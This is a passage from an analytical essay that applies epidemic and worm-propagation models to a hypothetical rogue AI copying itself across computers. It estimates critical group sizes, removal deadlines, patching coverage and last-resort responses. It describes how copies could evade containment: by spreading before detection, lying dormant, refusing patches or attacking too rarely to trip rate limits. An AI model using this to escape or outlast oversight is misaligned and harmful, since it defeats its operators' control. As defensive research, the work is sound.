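τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

R is now κp(N)/μ, which rises with N if larger groups succeed more often. The critical size is the N at which R reaches 1.

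Ecologists call this kind of threshold the strong Allee effect. In 1932, Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In species that depend on cooperation, for example to find food or fight off predators, a population can become too small to sustain itself. The effect is called weak if a larger population grows faster but there is no minimum size for growth.

To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for p(N). They treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work required grows exponentially with depth. They assume that a group's useful work is proportional to its size, and that each increase in depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. The result is

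p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × N^(−β)

where β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra copies help. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Suppose κ is 0.5, μ is 0.1, p(1) is 10% and β is 0.05. The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, which is 0.2. With these values, p(N) is 1 − 0.9 × N^(−0.05), which equals 0.2 when N = (0.9/0.8)^20, or about 10.5. Ten copies would slowly die out, on average, while 11 would slowly multiply.

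| Copies working together | Chance of success | R | Critical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | None needed |
| 10 | 19.8% | 0.99 | None needed |
| 11 | 20.2% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 1.43 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 36.3% | 1.81 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 2.16 | 54% |

The last column adds hardening to the model, on the assumption that hardening reduces κ in proportion to coverage and leaves p(N) unchanged. A defender who tested a single copy would find an R of 0.5 and conclude that hardening was unnecessary. To stop a group of any size, the defender would have to assume that every attempt succeeds, which gives an R0 of κ/μ, or 5, and a critical coverage of 80%.

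A population that shrinks when it is small could still reach the critical size if somebody released many copies at once, or if a company was already running thousands of agents when they began to act against its wishes. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem about fluids, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. They recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how the group's abilities grow, and repeat this for each new model.

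In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to grow. With a β of 0.035, the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and learn little about the danger from 500.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that two lineages of AI agents can each decline alone yet grow exponentially when they interact. For instance, one might be good at breaking into computers and the other at keeping copies running.

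### How far the cooperation model can be trusted

Nobody has measured p(N) for the task of adding new copies. As a rough check, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other values in the illustration unchanged, that range puts the critical size between about 6 and 111 copies. The formula fits reasonably well, but with only three group sizes, many other formulas would too, and they could give very different predictions for a thousand agents.

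The critical size is just as sensitive to losses. If defenders removed copies twice as fast, raising μ to 0.2, the critical size would rise from about 11 to more than 3,300. If μ were at least as large as κ, no group could grow, however well its members cooperated.

Several of the model's assumptions probably make growth look too easy. One is that useful work grows in proportion to the size of the group, but copies may duplicate one another's work or wait for a shared coordinator. Crawley and Tanaka show that if work grows only as N^0.72, the critical size in their example rises from 463 to 1,714. If communication is so congested that large groups get less done, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

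Joint success is a stronger assumption than it looks, because one successful attempt lets every copy add more at once, as if the group had opened a gate into a large data centre. In the illustration, success multiplies the population by 1.4 and failure multiplies it by 0.9. The average size of many such groups grows if each has more than about 11 copies, but a few lucky groups account for much of that average. A typical group grows only if 1.4^p × 0.9^(1 − p) is above 1, which requires a success rate of about 24% and about 28 copies. A smaller group can also reach the first threshold by luck, since one success would take eight copies to about 11.

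If a successful attempt instead made room for a fixed number of copies, the threshold would disappear. If each success made room for five more, for example, a small population would grow and a large one would shrink until it settled at about 10 copies. Whether cooperation leads to runaway growth therefore depends on what the group gains from a success as well as how often it succeeds.

The model also assumes that the same share of copies is lost at every size, but a larger group may be easier to notice. In the illustration, losses of 22% per attempt would be enough to stop 10,000 copies from growing, compared with 10% for a group of 10 or 11. But a large outbreak can also overwhelm responders. Suppose they can remove at most 10 copies during each attempt, and copies working alone add 5% to the population in that time. Fewer than 200 copies would then die out and more than 200 would multiply,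 so a critical size can arise without cooperation.

Finally, κ stays constant only while there are plenty of computers left to take over. Scarcity eventually ends any growth, and a small enough supply prevents growth from starting. If κ falls in proportion to the share of available computers that copies have filled, a group of 20 copies could still grow with 200 computers available, but no group of any size could grow with only 100.

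## Finding and removing copies quickly

Hardening gives each copy of a rogue AI fewer computers to infect, and removal gives it less time to infect them. For coverage f and infected lifetime L,

R = (1 − f) × βL

The outbreak is subcritical when this product is below 1, so faster removal can make up for missing coverage, and the reverse.

### How fast removal has to be

Defenders will rarely know β, but they can estimate it from the speed of an outbreak. While nobody is hardening or cleaning anything, the number of infected computers grows at the rate β and doubles in a time t = ln 2/β. Removal alone therefore keeps R below 1 if

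L < t/ln 2, or about 1.44t

With coverage f, the limit rises to 1.44t/(1 − f). The table shows this limit for Slammer's doubling time and for two assumed ones.

| Coverage | Doubling in 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | Doubling in 1 hour | Doubling in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds | 1.4 hours | 4.3 days |
| 50% | 25 seconds | 2.9 hours | 8.7 days |
| 80% | 1 minute | 7 hours | 22 days |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 14 hours | 43 days |
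| 99% | 20 minutes | 6 days | 14 months |

People could meet most of the limits in the last column, but only automatic systems could meet those for Slammer.

Slow removal makes the coverage target much harder to reach. If an outbreak doubles every three days and computers stay infected for 30 days, R0 is about 6.9 and the critical coverage is 86%. Cutting the infected period, L, to ten days, the typical time companies take to detect an intruder, lowers R0 to 2.3 and the critical coverage to 57%.

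These limits are too high if defenders measure the doubling time after they have started cleaning, because removal is already slowing the growth. Suppose an outbreak doubles every three days while computers stay infected for three days on average. Then β is the growth rate of 0.23 plus the removal rate of 0.33, or 0.56 a day, and the limit on L is 1.8 days instead of 4.3.

A few missed computers can also raise the average a lot. If defenders clean 95% of infected computers after one day but take six months to find the rest, L is about ten days.

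### Copies that spread before anyone notices

Health officials faced a similar problem with SARS in 2003, when they had no vaccine and relied on isolating sick people. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation is enough. Their answer depends on θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or in people who never have any. If isolation after symptoms is effective in a proportion ε of cases, then

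R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

Even perfect isolation leaves R at R0 × θ, so it works only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that each person infects, on average, fewer than one other before falling visibly ill. The table compares this limit with Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four diseases.

| Disease | R0 | Limit on θ with perfect isolation | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | 25% to 50% | Below 11% |
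| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 10% to 25% | 0% to 20% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 5% at the highest R0 | 30% to 50% |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | 20% at the highest R0 | Above 80% |

SARS was therefore the easiest of the four to control. HIV has a modest R0, but isolating people once they developed AIDS would have done little to stop its early spread. Delays in isolating people have the same effect as a higher θ, because a sick person who waits two days before going to hospital can infect others during that time.

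For a rogue AI, θ is the share of new infections that a copy causes before defenders could notice it. At an R0 of 6.9, isolation alone can stop the spread only if θ is below about 14%, even if defenders then isolate every infected computer at once. If θ is 30% and isolation is 90% effective, R is 2.6. This is still above 1, so the AI would keep spreading without other measures, but isolation lowers the critical coverage from 86% to 61%.

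A copy that spreads without doing visible damage has a high θ, like HIV. A dormant copy infects no machines, but it could restart the outbreak after defenders think they have removed every copy. Copies can also stay hidden by attacking less often, which slows the outbreak but leaves R unchanged if they survive proportionately longer.

Computers have one advantage over people here, which is that the act of spreading can itself reveal the infection. Suppose defenders have a chance d of noticing each attempt and isolate the attacking computer immediately afterwards. A copy then makes 1/d attempts on average. With the 39% success rate of Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm,

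R = 0.39 × (1 − f)/d

To bring R down to 1, defenders have to notice 39% of the attacker's attempts if every computer is vulnerable, but only about 8% at 80% coverage, because most attempts then fail but still give defenders a chance to spot the attacker.

Contact tracing can help when isolation comes too late. Fraser and colleagues found that tracing and quarantining the contacts of each case could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing made no difference when θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was very high. The equivalent for computers is to check every machine that an infected one has connected to, which requires connection records that the AI could not alter.

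### Blocking infected computers

Network operators can stop a computer from infecting others by blocking its traffic, even before anyone cleans it. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly operators would have to do this against a worm like Code Red. In the simulation, 360,000 computers were vulnerable, and each infected one tried ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as successful if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

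The study compared two defences, assuming at first that the whole internet used them. To contain the worm, blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from each computer known to be infected, had to start within 20 minutes of that computer's infection. Content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches a description of the worm, had to start within two hours of the first infection anywhere.

The 20-minute limit follows from the threshold. At ten attempts a second, a computer infects about three others an hour, or one every 20 minutes on average. The earlier limit of 33 minutes for Code Red used the lower rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the outbreak. Filtering allows more time because one description protects everyone at once.

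But filtering works only if the copies resemble one another. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed form for every computer, filtering would be no better than blacklisting. The AI agents in Palisade's tests already transferred files and set up copies differently from run to run, so defenders should probably plan around the stricter limit for blacklisting.

Defenders have much less time to stop faster worms. When a worm made 100 infection attempts a second, they had to blacklist each infected computer within three minutes, or start filtering within 18 minutes, to keep the infected share to 10%.

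The results were worse when only some networks took part. With filtering after two hours, the Code Red-like worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers when the customers of 75% of networks filtered their traffic. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the total below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But a worm that made 100 attempts a second infected at least 18% even when the top 100 providers reacted instantly. Those providers covered 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable computers, and the worm spread along the rest.

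That simulation did not include removal, which could have dealt with the leak. If the routes left open are spread evenly, blocking 98.9% of all routes lowers R as much as 98.9% coverage does. The limit on L then rises from 20 minutes to about 30 hours for the Code Red-like worm, and to about three hours for the worm ten times as fast. Moore and colleagues thought human administrators could not routinely respond within 24 hours, so administrators might contain the slower worm this way but not the faster one.

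### Rate limits

Another defence limits how quickly a computer can contact new addresses. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) found that if half the internet adopted such limits, a worm's speed would fall by half at best. Adoption by 90% would slow it tenfold. Infected computers without the limit still attack everyone at full speed, so owners who adopt it gain no special protection.

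Brumley and colleagues' model doesn't include removal either, so a slower worm still infects every vulnerable computer eventually. With removal, halving the average rate of infection also halves R, which is enough to stop the spread if R0 is below 2. At an R0 of 6.9, even a rate limit that completely stopped infected computers from attacking would have to be in place on at least 86% of computers, the same share as for perfect hardening.

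Rate limits may do little against an AI that chooses its attempts carefully. Guan and colleagues' worm seems to have made only about 50 attempts in a week across its whole network, far fewer than many ordinary programs make in an hour.

Brumley and colleagues recommend hardening computers in advance and also using a filter that defenders create soon after an outbreak begins. They calculate that blacklisting has to take effect within about ten seconds to stop the Slammer worm. If hardening on every computer stopped nine in ten infection attempts, defenders would have 100 seconds. The extra time matters most against a worm that starts with a list of vulnerable computers and attacks only those. In their simulations, such worms spread too fast for defences that took 30 seconds or more to react, unless hardening had slowed the worms first.

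### The race between patch and worm

Defenders can also try to repair computers during an outbreak. Shakkottai and Srikant's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* compares two ways of distributing a patch that both removes a worm and closes the weakness it used. Its example has 360,000 vulnerable computers and uses the rate fitted to Code Red, 1.8 new infections an hour.

A fixed group of servers sends out patches at a constant rate, while the worm grows exponentially. In the example, about 200,000 computers are infected after seven hours, and clearing the worm takes about 25 hours. If each patched computer instead passes the patch to others, the number of patched computers grows exponentially too. When the patch spreads twice as fast as the worm, infections peak at around a thousand and the worm is gone in about five hours.

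How fast the patch spreads relative to the worm matters a great deal, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the worm and the patch each start on one computer, and the patch spreads g times as fast.

1. After a time T, the worm has reached about exp(βT) computers and the patch about exp(gβT).
2. The patch has reached all N computers when exp(gβT) = N.
3. By then the worm has reached N^(1/g) computers.

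For 360,000 computers, this is 600 if g is 2 and about 5,000 if g is 1.5. If the patch is no faster than the worm, it gives no protection under this formula.

If the worm has already infected 100 computers when the patch starts to spread, the peak rises from 600 infected computers to roughly 60,000. Shakkottai and Srikant assume that few computers are infected when the patch comes out, but Moore and colleagues note that developing and testing a patch usually takes days. Slammer would have finished spreading long before then, but an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow only about threefold in five days.

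The model also assumes that infected computers accept the patch. An AI with administrative control of a computer could refuse it, so defenders might have to disconnect the machine and repair it by hand.

### Protective programs that spread by themselves

Sharing patches between computers helps only those whose owners have agreed to take part. Some researchers have therefore proposed "white worms", which would break into vulnerable devices without permission and repair them. In *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems* (2026), Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues model a white worm competing with a malicious one among internet-connected household devices.

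Their white worm tries to behave ethically. After entering a device, it notifies the owner and waits. If the owner repairs the device, the white worm deletes itself. Otherwise it wakes up, spreads to other devices for a while, repairs the one it is on and then deletes itself. Its reproduction number is therefore

R0 = devices infected while active × chance of waking before the owner acts

Giving owners time to act first makes the white worm less effective. If each active copy would infect an average of 1.5 other devices, but half of owners act before the copy on their device becomes active, the worm's R0 is 0.75 and it dies out. The devices it never reaches remain vulnerable to the malicious worm.

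Their formula gives the rate at which a white worm must spread to stop a malicious one. Suppose the malicious worm infects one device a day at first, and the white worm is active for a day on average. If the white worm becomes active immediately, it has to infect more than two devices a day to keep the malicious worm from growing. If it takes a day on average to become active, and owners also take a day to respond, it has to infect more than six.

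White worms may also be illegal. Teixeira and colleagues point out that entering and changing other people's devices conflicts with the European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which bans unauthorised access and modification whatever the intent. They conclude that a white worm has to be intrusive to be effective, and suggest coordinated automatic updates as a safer way to get similar protection.

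### Cleaning without repair

Teixeira and colleagues also warn that restarting a device may remove both worms and leave it as vulnerable as before. As in the SIS model, it can then be infected again, sometimes almost at once. If Slammer had infected 90% of vulnerable computers and were still spreading at its early rate, a cleaned computer would be reinfected after about 14 seconds on average. If an outbreak doubles every three days and has infected 10% of computers, the average is about six weeks, which leaves time for a repair.

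Defenders who only clean computers have to keep cleaning quickly for as long as any copy survives, whereas each repair adds to coverage. For example, if R0 is 2 in a population of 10,000 computers, owners have to repair 5,000 to reach the critical coverage. This takes 5,000 cleanings if they repair every computer they clean, but 25,000 if they repair only one in five.

If an AI can exploit several weaknesses, defenders have to fix more than the one it used last time. They also have to cancel any passwords it stole, since it could use them to get back into a cleaned machine.

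### Last-resort responses to a rogue AI

If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines some of these, but only ones that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. They would be used against an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) quotes Vermeer as saying that people propose "these wild options" without asking whether they would work.

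| Option | Intended effect | Main doubt | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting AI | Finds and deletes copies | It may need so much independence that people cannot control it | A second AI out of control |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI may learn to remove them | Programs that are hard to remove afterwards |
| Internet shutdown | Slows copying and coordination | Many alternative routes would remain | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
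| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space disable electronics | Buildings shield much of the equipment inside | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear war |

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunting AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. In the epidemic model, the hunting AI's purpose is to shorten L, so it would have to keep searching. If the weaknesses remained, a single sweep that deleted 90% of copies would set back an outbreak that doubles every three days by only ten days.

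A complete internet shutdown is probably impossible. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important cable groups could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. A capable AI might also find routes that ordinary software does not use.

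Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain the AI. If computers stay infected for 30 days on average, a week with no new infections would reduce the number of infected computers by about 21%. The outbreak would resume when the internet came back unless defenders had used the week to clean and repair computers much faster than usual. They would have to organise that work without the internet.

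Using an electromagnetic pulse looks like the worst option. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold. Nobody can know the real effect without trying it, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The damage might also hinder people's response more than it hindered the AI.

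Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries. His analysis deliberately leaves out local measures such as segmenting networks or cutting power to particular data centres. These measures are closer to the quarantines described above and could be useful much earlier in an outbreak.

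### Preparing for an emergency

Every delay in recognising an outbreak or deciding what to do gives it time to grow. If the number of infected computers doubles every three days, a nine-day delay means eight times as many computers to clean.

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), suggests that such delays are likely. It found that governments and companies had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control over AI and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relied mainly on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, although a model may behave differently once in use. Models that anyone can download and modify are even harder to monitor.

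Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and detection criteria, track large computing resources, and consider making developers report serious incidents. They also recommend that developers prepare containment measures in advance and practise using them. RAND has also run exercises for government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

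## How much coverage owners achieve

Emergency responses matter less if owners have already hardened enough computers. The critical coverage is 80% at an R0 of 5 and 93% at an R0 of 15, assuming perfect protection and even mixing. Company records suggest that owners can approach these levels against a single flaw, but only well after attackers have started exploiting it.

### Company computers

The best data concern flaws that attackers are known to use, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalogue. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered about 13,000 organisations in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), they had fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

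The 26% is the share of flaws that organisations had fully repaired, whereas coverage in the model is the share of computers repaired. An organisation that has repaired a flaw on 99 of its 100 computers has 99% coverage for that flaw but has not fully repaired it. According to Blizine (2026), organisations had partly repaired another 58% of the flaws and left 16% untouched.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, has figures that come closer to measuring coverage. It counts instances, where each instance is one flaw on one machine. The table uses the 2025 results from Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, and adds the highest R0 at which each level of coverage would hold R at 1.

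| Time | Instances repaired | Highest R0 contained |
|---|---|---|
| When CISA lists the flaw | 12% | 1.1 |
| 28 days later | 65% | 2.9 |
| Eventually | 91% | 11 |

Among Qualys's customers, seven in eight instances of a flaw were still unfixed when CISA confirmed that attackers were using it. Other companies may do worse, since Qualys's customers pay for a service that finds their flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median repair time of 87 days. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers in a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to patch critical systems.

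Qualys found that owners closed more instances in 2025 than ever before, but the total had grown 7.7-fold in four years. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* puts the median number of catalogued flaws an organisation had to repair at 16, up from 11. If owners closed each flaw on 91% of machines, independently of the others, a computer that started with all 16 would have a 22% chance of having every one closed.

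Some of the neglect is deliberate. A survey of 1,300 security leaders for the software company Chainguard found that 66% of those at companies with over $1 billion in revenue knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) lists their main reasons as disruption to operations and competing revenue priorities. Smaller companies more often had trouble testing patches. Chainguard sells software meant to reduce patching work, so it has an interest in the result.

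### Cloud accounts and home computers

Cloud providers can repair their shared systems centrally, but customers still have to configure their own accounts safely, because software updates don't fix problems such as weak passwords. Verizon studied companies that other organisations rely on and found that only 23% had fully fixed missing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took close to eight months.

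The clearest figures for home computers are for Windows 10. Microsoft stopped supporting it in October 2025, except on PCs enrolled in an extended update programme.

- Worldwide, 41.7% of Windows PCs still ran it that month, according to TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone*.
- GB News' *Windows 11 reaches impressive milestone* gives 26% for February 2026. The same source of data had shown 36% a month earlier, and so steep a fall suggests that these estimates are rough.
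- In German households the share was 48% in January 2026, or about 21 million PCs, as Windows Latest (2026) reported.
- Among company PCs it was about 17% in August, according to Windows Latest.

Some of these PCs are still protected. Gelling (2026), in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, reports that Microsoft will now send security updates to enrolled PCs until 12 October 2027. The shares are therefore upper limits on the proportion left unprotected. If no German household enrolled, coverage among those households would be at most 52%, which would contain an R0 of only 2.1. The figures also leave out routers, cameras and television boxes, many of which get updates for a shorter time than a PC.

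### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Repair times matter more when attackers act quickly, as they often do. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days between disclosure and first use. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or getting a user to do anything, and a fast worm needs flaws of this kind.

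Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch came out. In 2018 they began 63 days after, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

*The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to contradict this. Across 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue, the median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 242 days, and the gap was more than a year for 45% of them. Much of the difference arises because Rapid7 counted flaws that attackers had newly taken up, while CISA's catalogue, started in 2021, includes many older flaws, some added long after attackers first used them.

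Both patterns would help a rogue AI. It could spread through a new flaw before most owners had acted, and it could look for the 9% of instances of an old flaw that owners seem never to close.

### Why coverage has to be renewed

A vaccinated person usually stays immune for years, but a fully patched computer is protected only until somebody finds another flaw in it. The coverage owners can sustain depends on how long protection lasts and how quickly they restore it.

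1. Suppose a host stays protected for an average time P before a new flaw ends its protection. It then stays open for an average time W, until its owner hardens it again.
2. It is protected for a share P/(P + W) of the time. If hosts lose protection at different moments, this is also the average coverage.
3. Coverage has to be at least 1 − 1/R0, which gives

W ≤ P/(R0 − 1)

If P is 90 days and R0 is 5, owners have to harden their hosts again within about 22 days on average. At an R0 of 15 they have about 6 days.

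Rearranging the formula gives 1 + P/W as the highest R0 that owners can contain. The next table applies this limit to three repair times. These match the medians that Qualys, Verizon and Moody's found, but the values of P are assumptions.

| Average repair time, W | Coverage if P is 90 days | Highest R0 contained | Highest R0 if P is 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 91% | 11 | 4.3 |
| 43 days | 68% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
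| 87 days | 51% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

These results are too optimistic because they use median repair times. The formula needs the average, which a few very slow repairs can raise far above the median. Suppose owners repair 91% of flaws in 10 days and the other 9% in two years. The median is 10 days but the average is 75, so with a P of 90 days, coverage is 55%, not the 90% that the median gives. If the slow repairs always happen on the same 9% of machines, coverage is 83%, because the other machines are open only 10% of the time.

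Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that at 1,293 companies, between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. The same example helps to explain why the share is so high. A count of the flaws open at any one time consists mostly of those that are slow to be repaired, so the figure in the example would be 77%, even though owners repair nine flaws in ten within 10 days.

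P gets shorter as flaws are discovered faster. Dontje (2026) reports in *There's only so much code* that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while the number known to be exploited rose 37%. If P is inversely proportional to the number of exploited flaws, it falls from 90 days to 66, and the deadline at an R0 of 5 falls from 22 days to 16. If P is inversely proportional to the number of published flaws, the deadline falls to 11 days.

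The formula fails when a single flaw makes most hosts vulnerable on the same day, because coverage that day is close to zero, regardless of the yearly average.

### What AI-assisted repair achieved in 2026

AI systems found flaws in 2026 far faster than people repaired them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the rise is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find.

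The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

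In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had recorded 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were patched. In just over five months, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic was reporting 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

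VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has a stronger point about duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. It attributes the rise partly to other people finding the same flaws while the reports were pending, and attackers could find them during that time too.

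False alarms also take up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that such backlogs have forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close. Checking each finding before reporting it is slow but seems to help. KIberblick, which does this for its own small search, says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports.

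### Whether AI favours defenders or attackers

The argument for defenders is that old software contains a limited number of flaws, and AI can find them before attackers do. In early 2026 Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Dontje expects discoveries to level off once developers have worked through the backlog and check new code with AI before releasing it. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, already sees signs that the surge has peaked.

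Attackers have also exploited few of the newly discovered flaws. Dontje counts three exploited flaws among the 975 that Microsoft announced in September 2026, and VulnCheck found two among 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Rapid7 found AI playing a working role in only 8% of the threat reports it followed.

The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from the delay between finding a flaw and repairing it everywhere. A patch shows attackers where the weakness was, and AI helps them work that out faster, so they can exploit the flaw on systems whose owners are slow to install the patch. Finding flaws also takes much less skill than it used to. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a website add-on with more than 40,000 users.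 Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

The low exploitation rates are less reassuring about a rogue AI than about today's attackers. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, so defenders can repair those first. Human attackers may ignore the rest because developing an attack takes time and they already have enough working ones. An AI that could develop attacks with little effort would have less reason to be selective.

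Patching everything quickly is also risky. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others within a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reports linking them to rushed patches. AI probably helps defenders most where one company both writes the software and installs the updates, as with a browser, and helps attackers most where a volunteer has to write the patch and thousands of owners then have to install it.

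### Free riding

Even owners who could harden their computers may decide it isn't worth doing. Chris Bauch and David Earn analysed the equivalent decision about vaccination in *Vaccination and the Theory of Games* (2004). In their model, people vaccinate if the risk from infection seems greater than the risk from the vaccine. As more people vaccinate, the infection becomes rarer, and people who haven't vaccinated have less reason to do so.

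For computers, let x be the cost of hardening divided by what an infection would cost the owner. In Bauch and Earn's model, new hosts steadily replace old ones, and an unprotected host's chance of eventually being infected is 1 − 1/R. Owners harden until that chance falls to x, so coverage settles at

f = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − x))

The coverage owners achieve is below the critical coverage whenever hardening costs anything. At the critical coverage, an unhardened host would face no risk from an outbreak, so no owner would pay to harden the last host needed to reach it. The table shows the shortfall for an R0 of 5, where the critical coverage is 80%.

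| Cost of hardening, as a share of the owner's loss | Voluntary coverage |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

Free riding is therefore a small problem if hardening costs much less than an infection would cost the owner. A rogue AI could make it a large problem by doing little harm to its hosts. Suppose hardening costs $50. If an infection would cost the owner $500, coverage settles at 78%. If the AI only uses some processing power, and an infection would cost the owner $60, nobody hardens, however much damage the AI does to others.

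Bad experiences with patches also lower coverage. If outages led owners to believe that patching cost 40% of their likely loss rather than 10%, coverage would fall from 78% to 67%. Attackers who seek out the last vulnerable computers raise it, as in Rufino and colleagues' model.

### When neglect discourages others

In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described nearly the opposite of free riding on other people's protection: owners give up on protecting themselves because others are unprotected. One of their examples is an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but not bags transferred from other airlines. The less carefully the other airlines screen, the less the airline gains from its own screening.

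Suppose a company faces a 10% chance a year of a direct attack that would cost it $100,000. Hardening stops direct attacks but not infections that arrive through trusted partners, and each negligent partner has a 20% chance of passing one on. If a second infection adds no damage, hardening prevents a loss only when no partner infects the company.

| Negligent partners | Yearly value of hardening |
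|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $6,400 |
| 3 | $5,100 |
| 10 | $1,100 |

If hardening costs $6,000 a year, the company will pay for it when two of its partners are negligent, but not when three are. A group of such companies can settle into a state where all of them harden or none do, and one company's neglect of hardening can lead the others to neglect it too.

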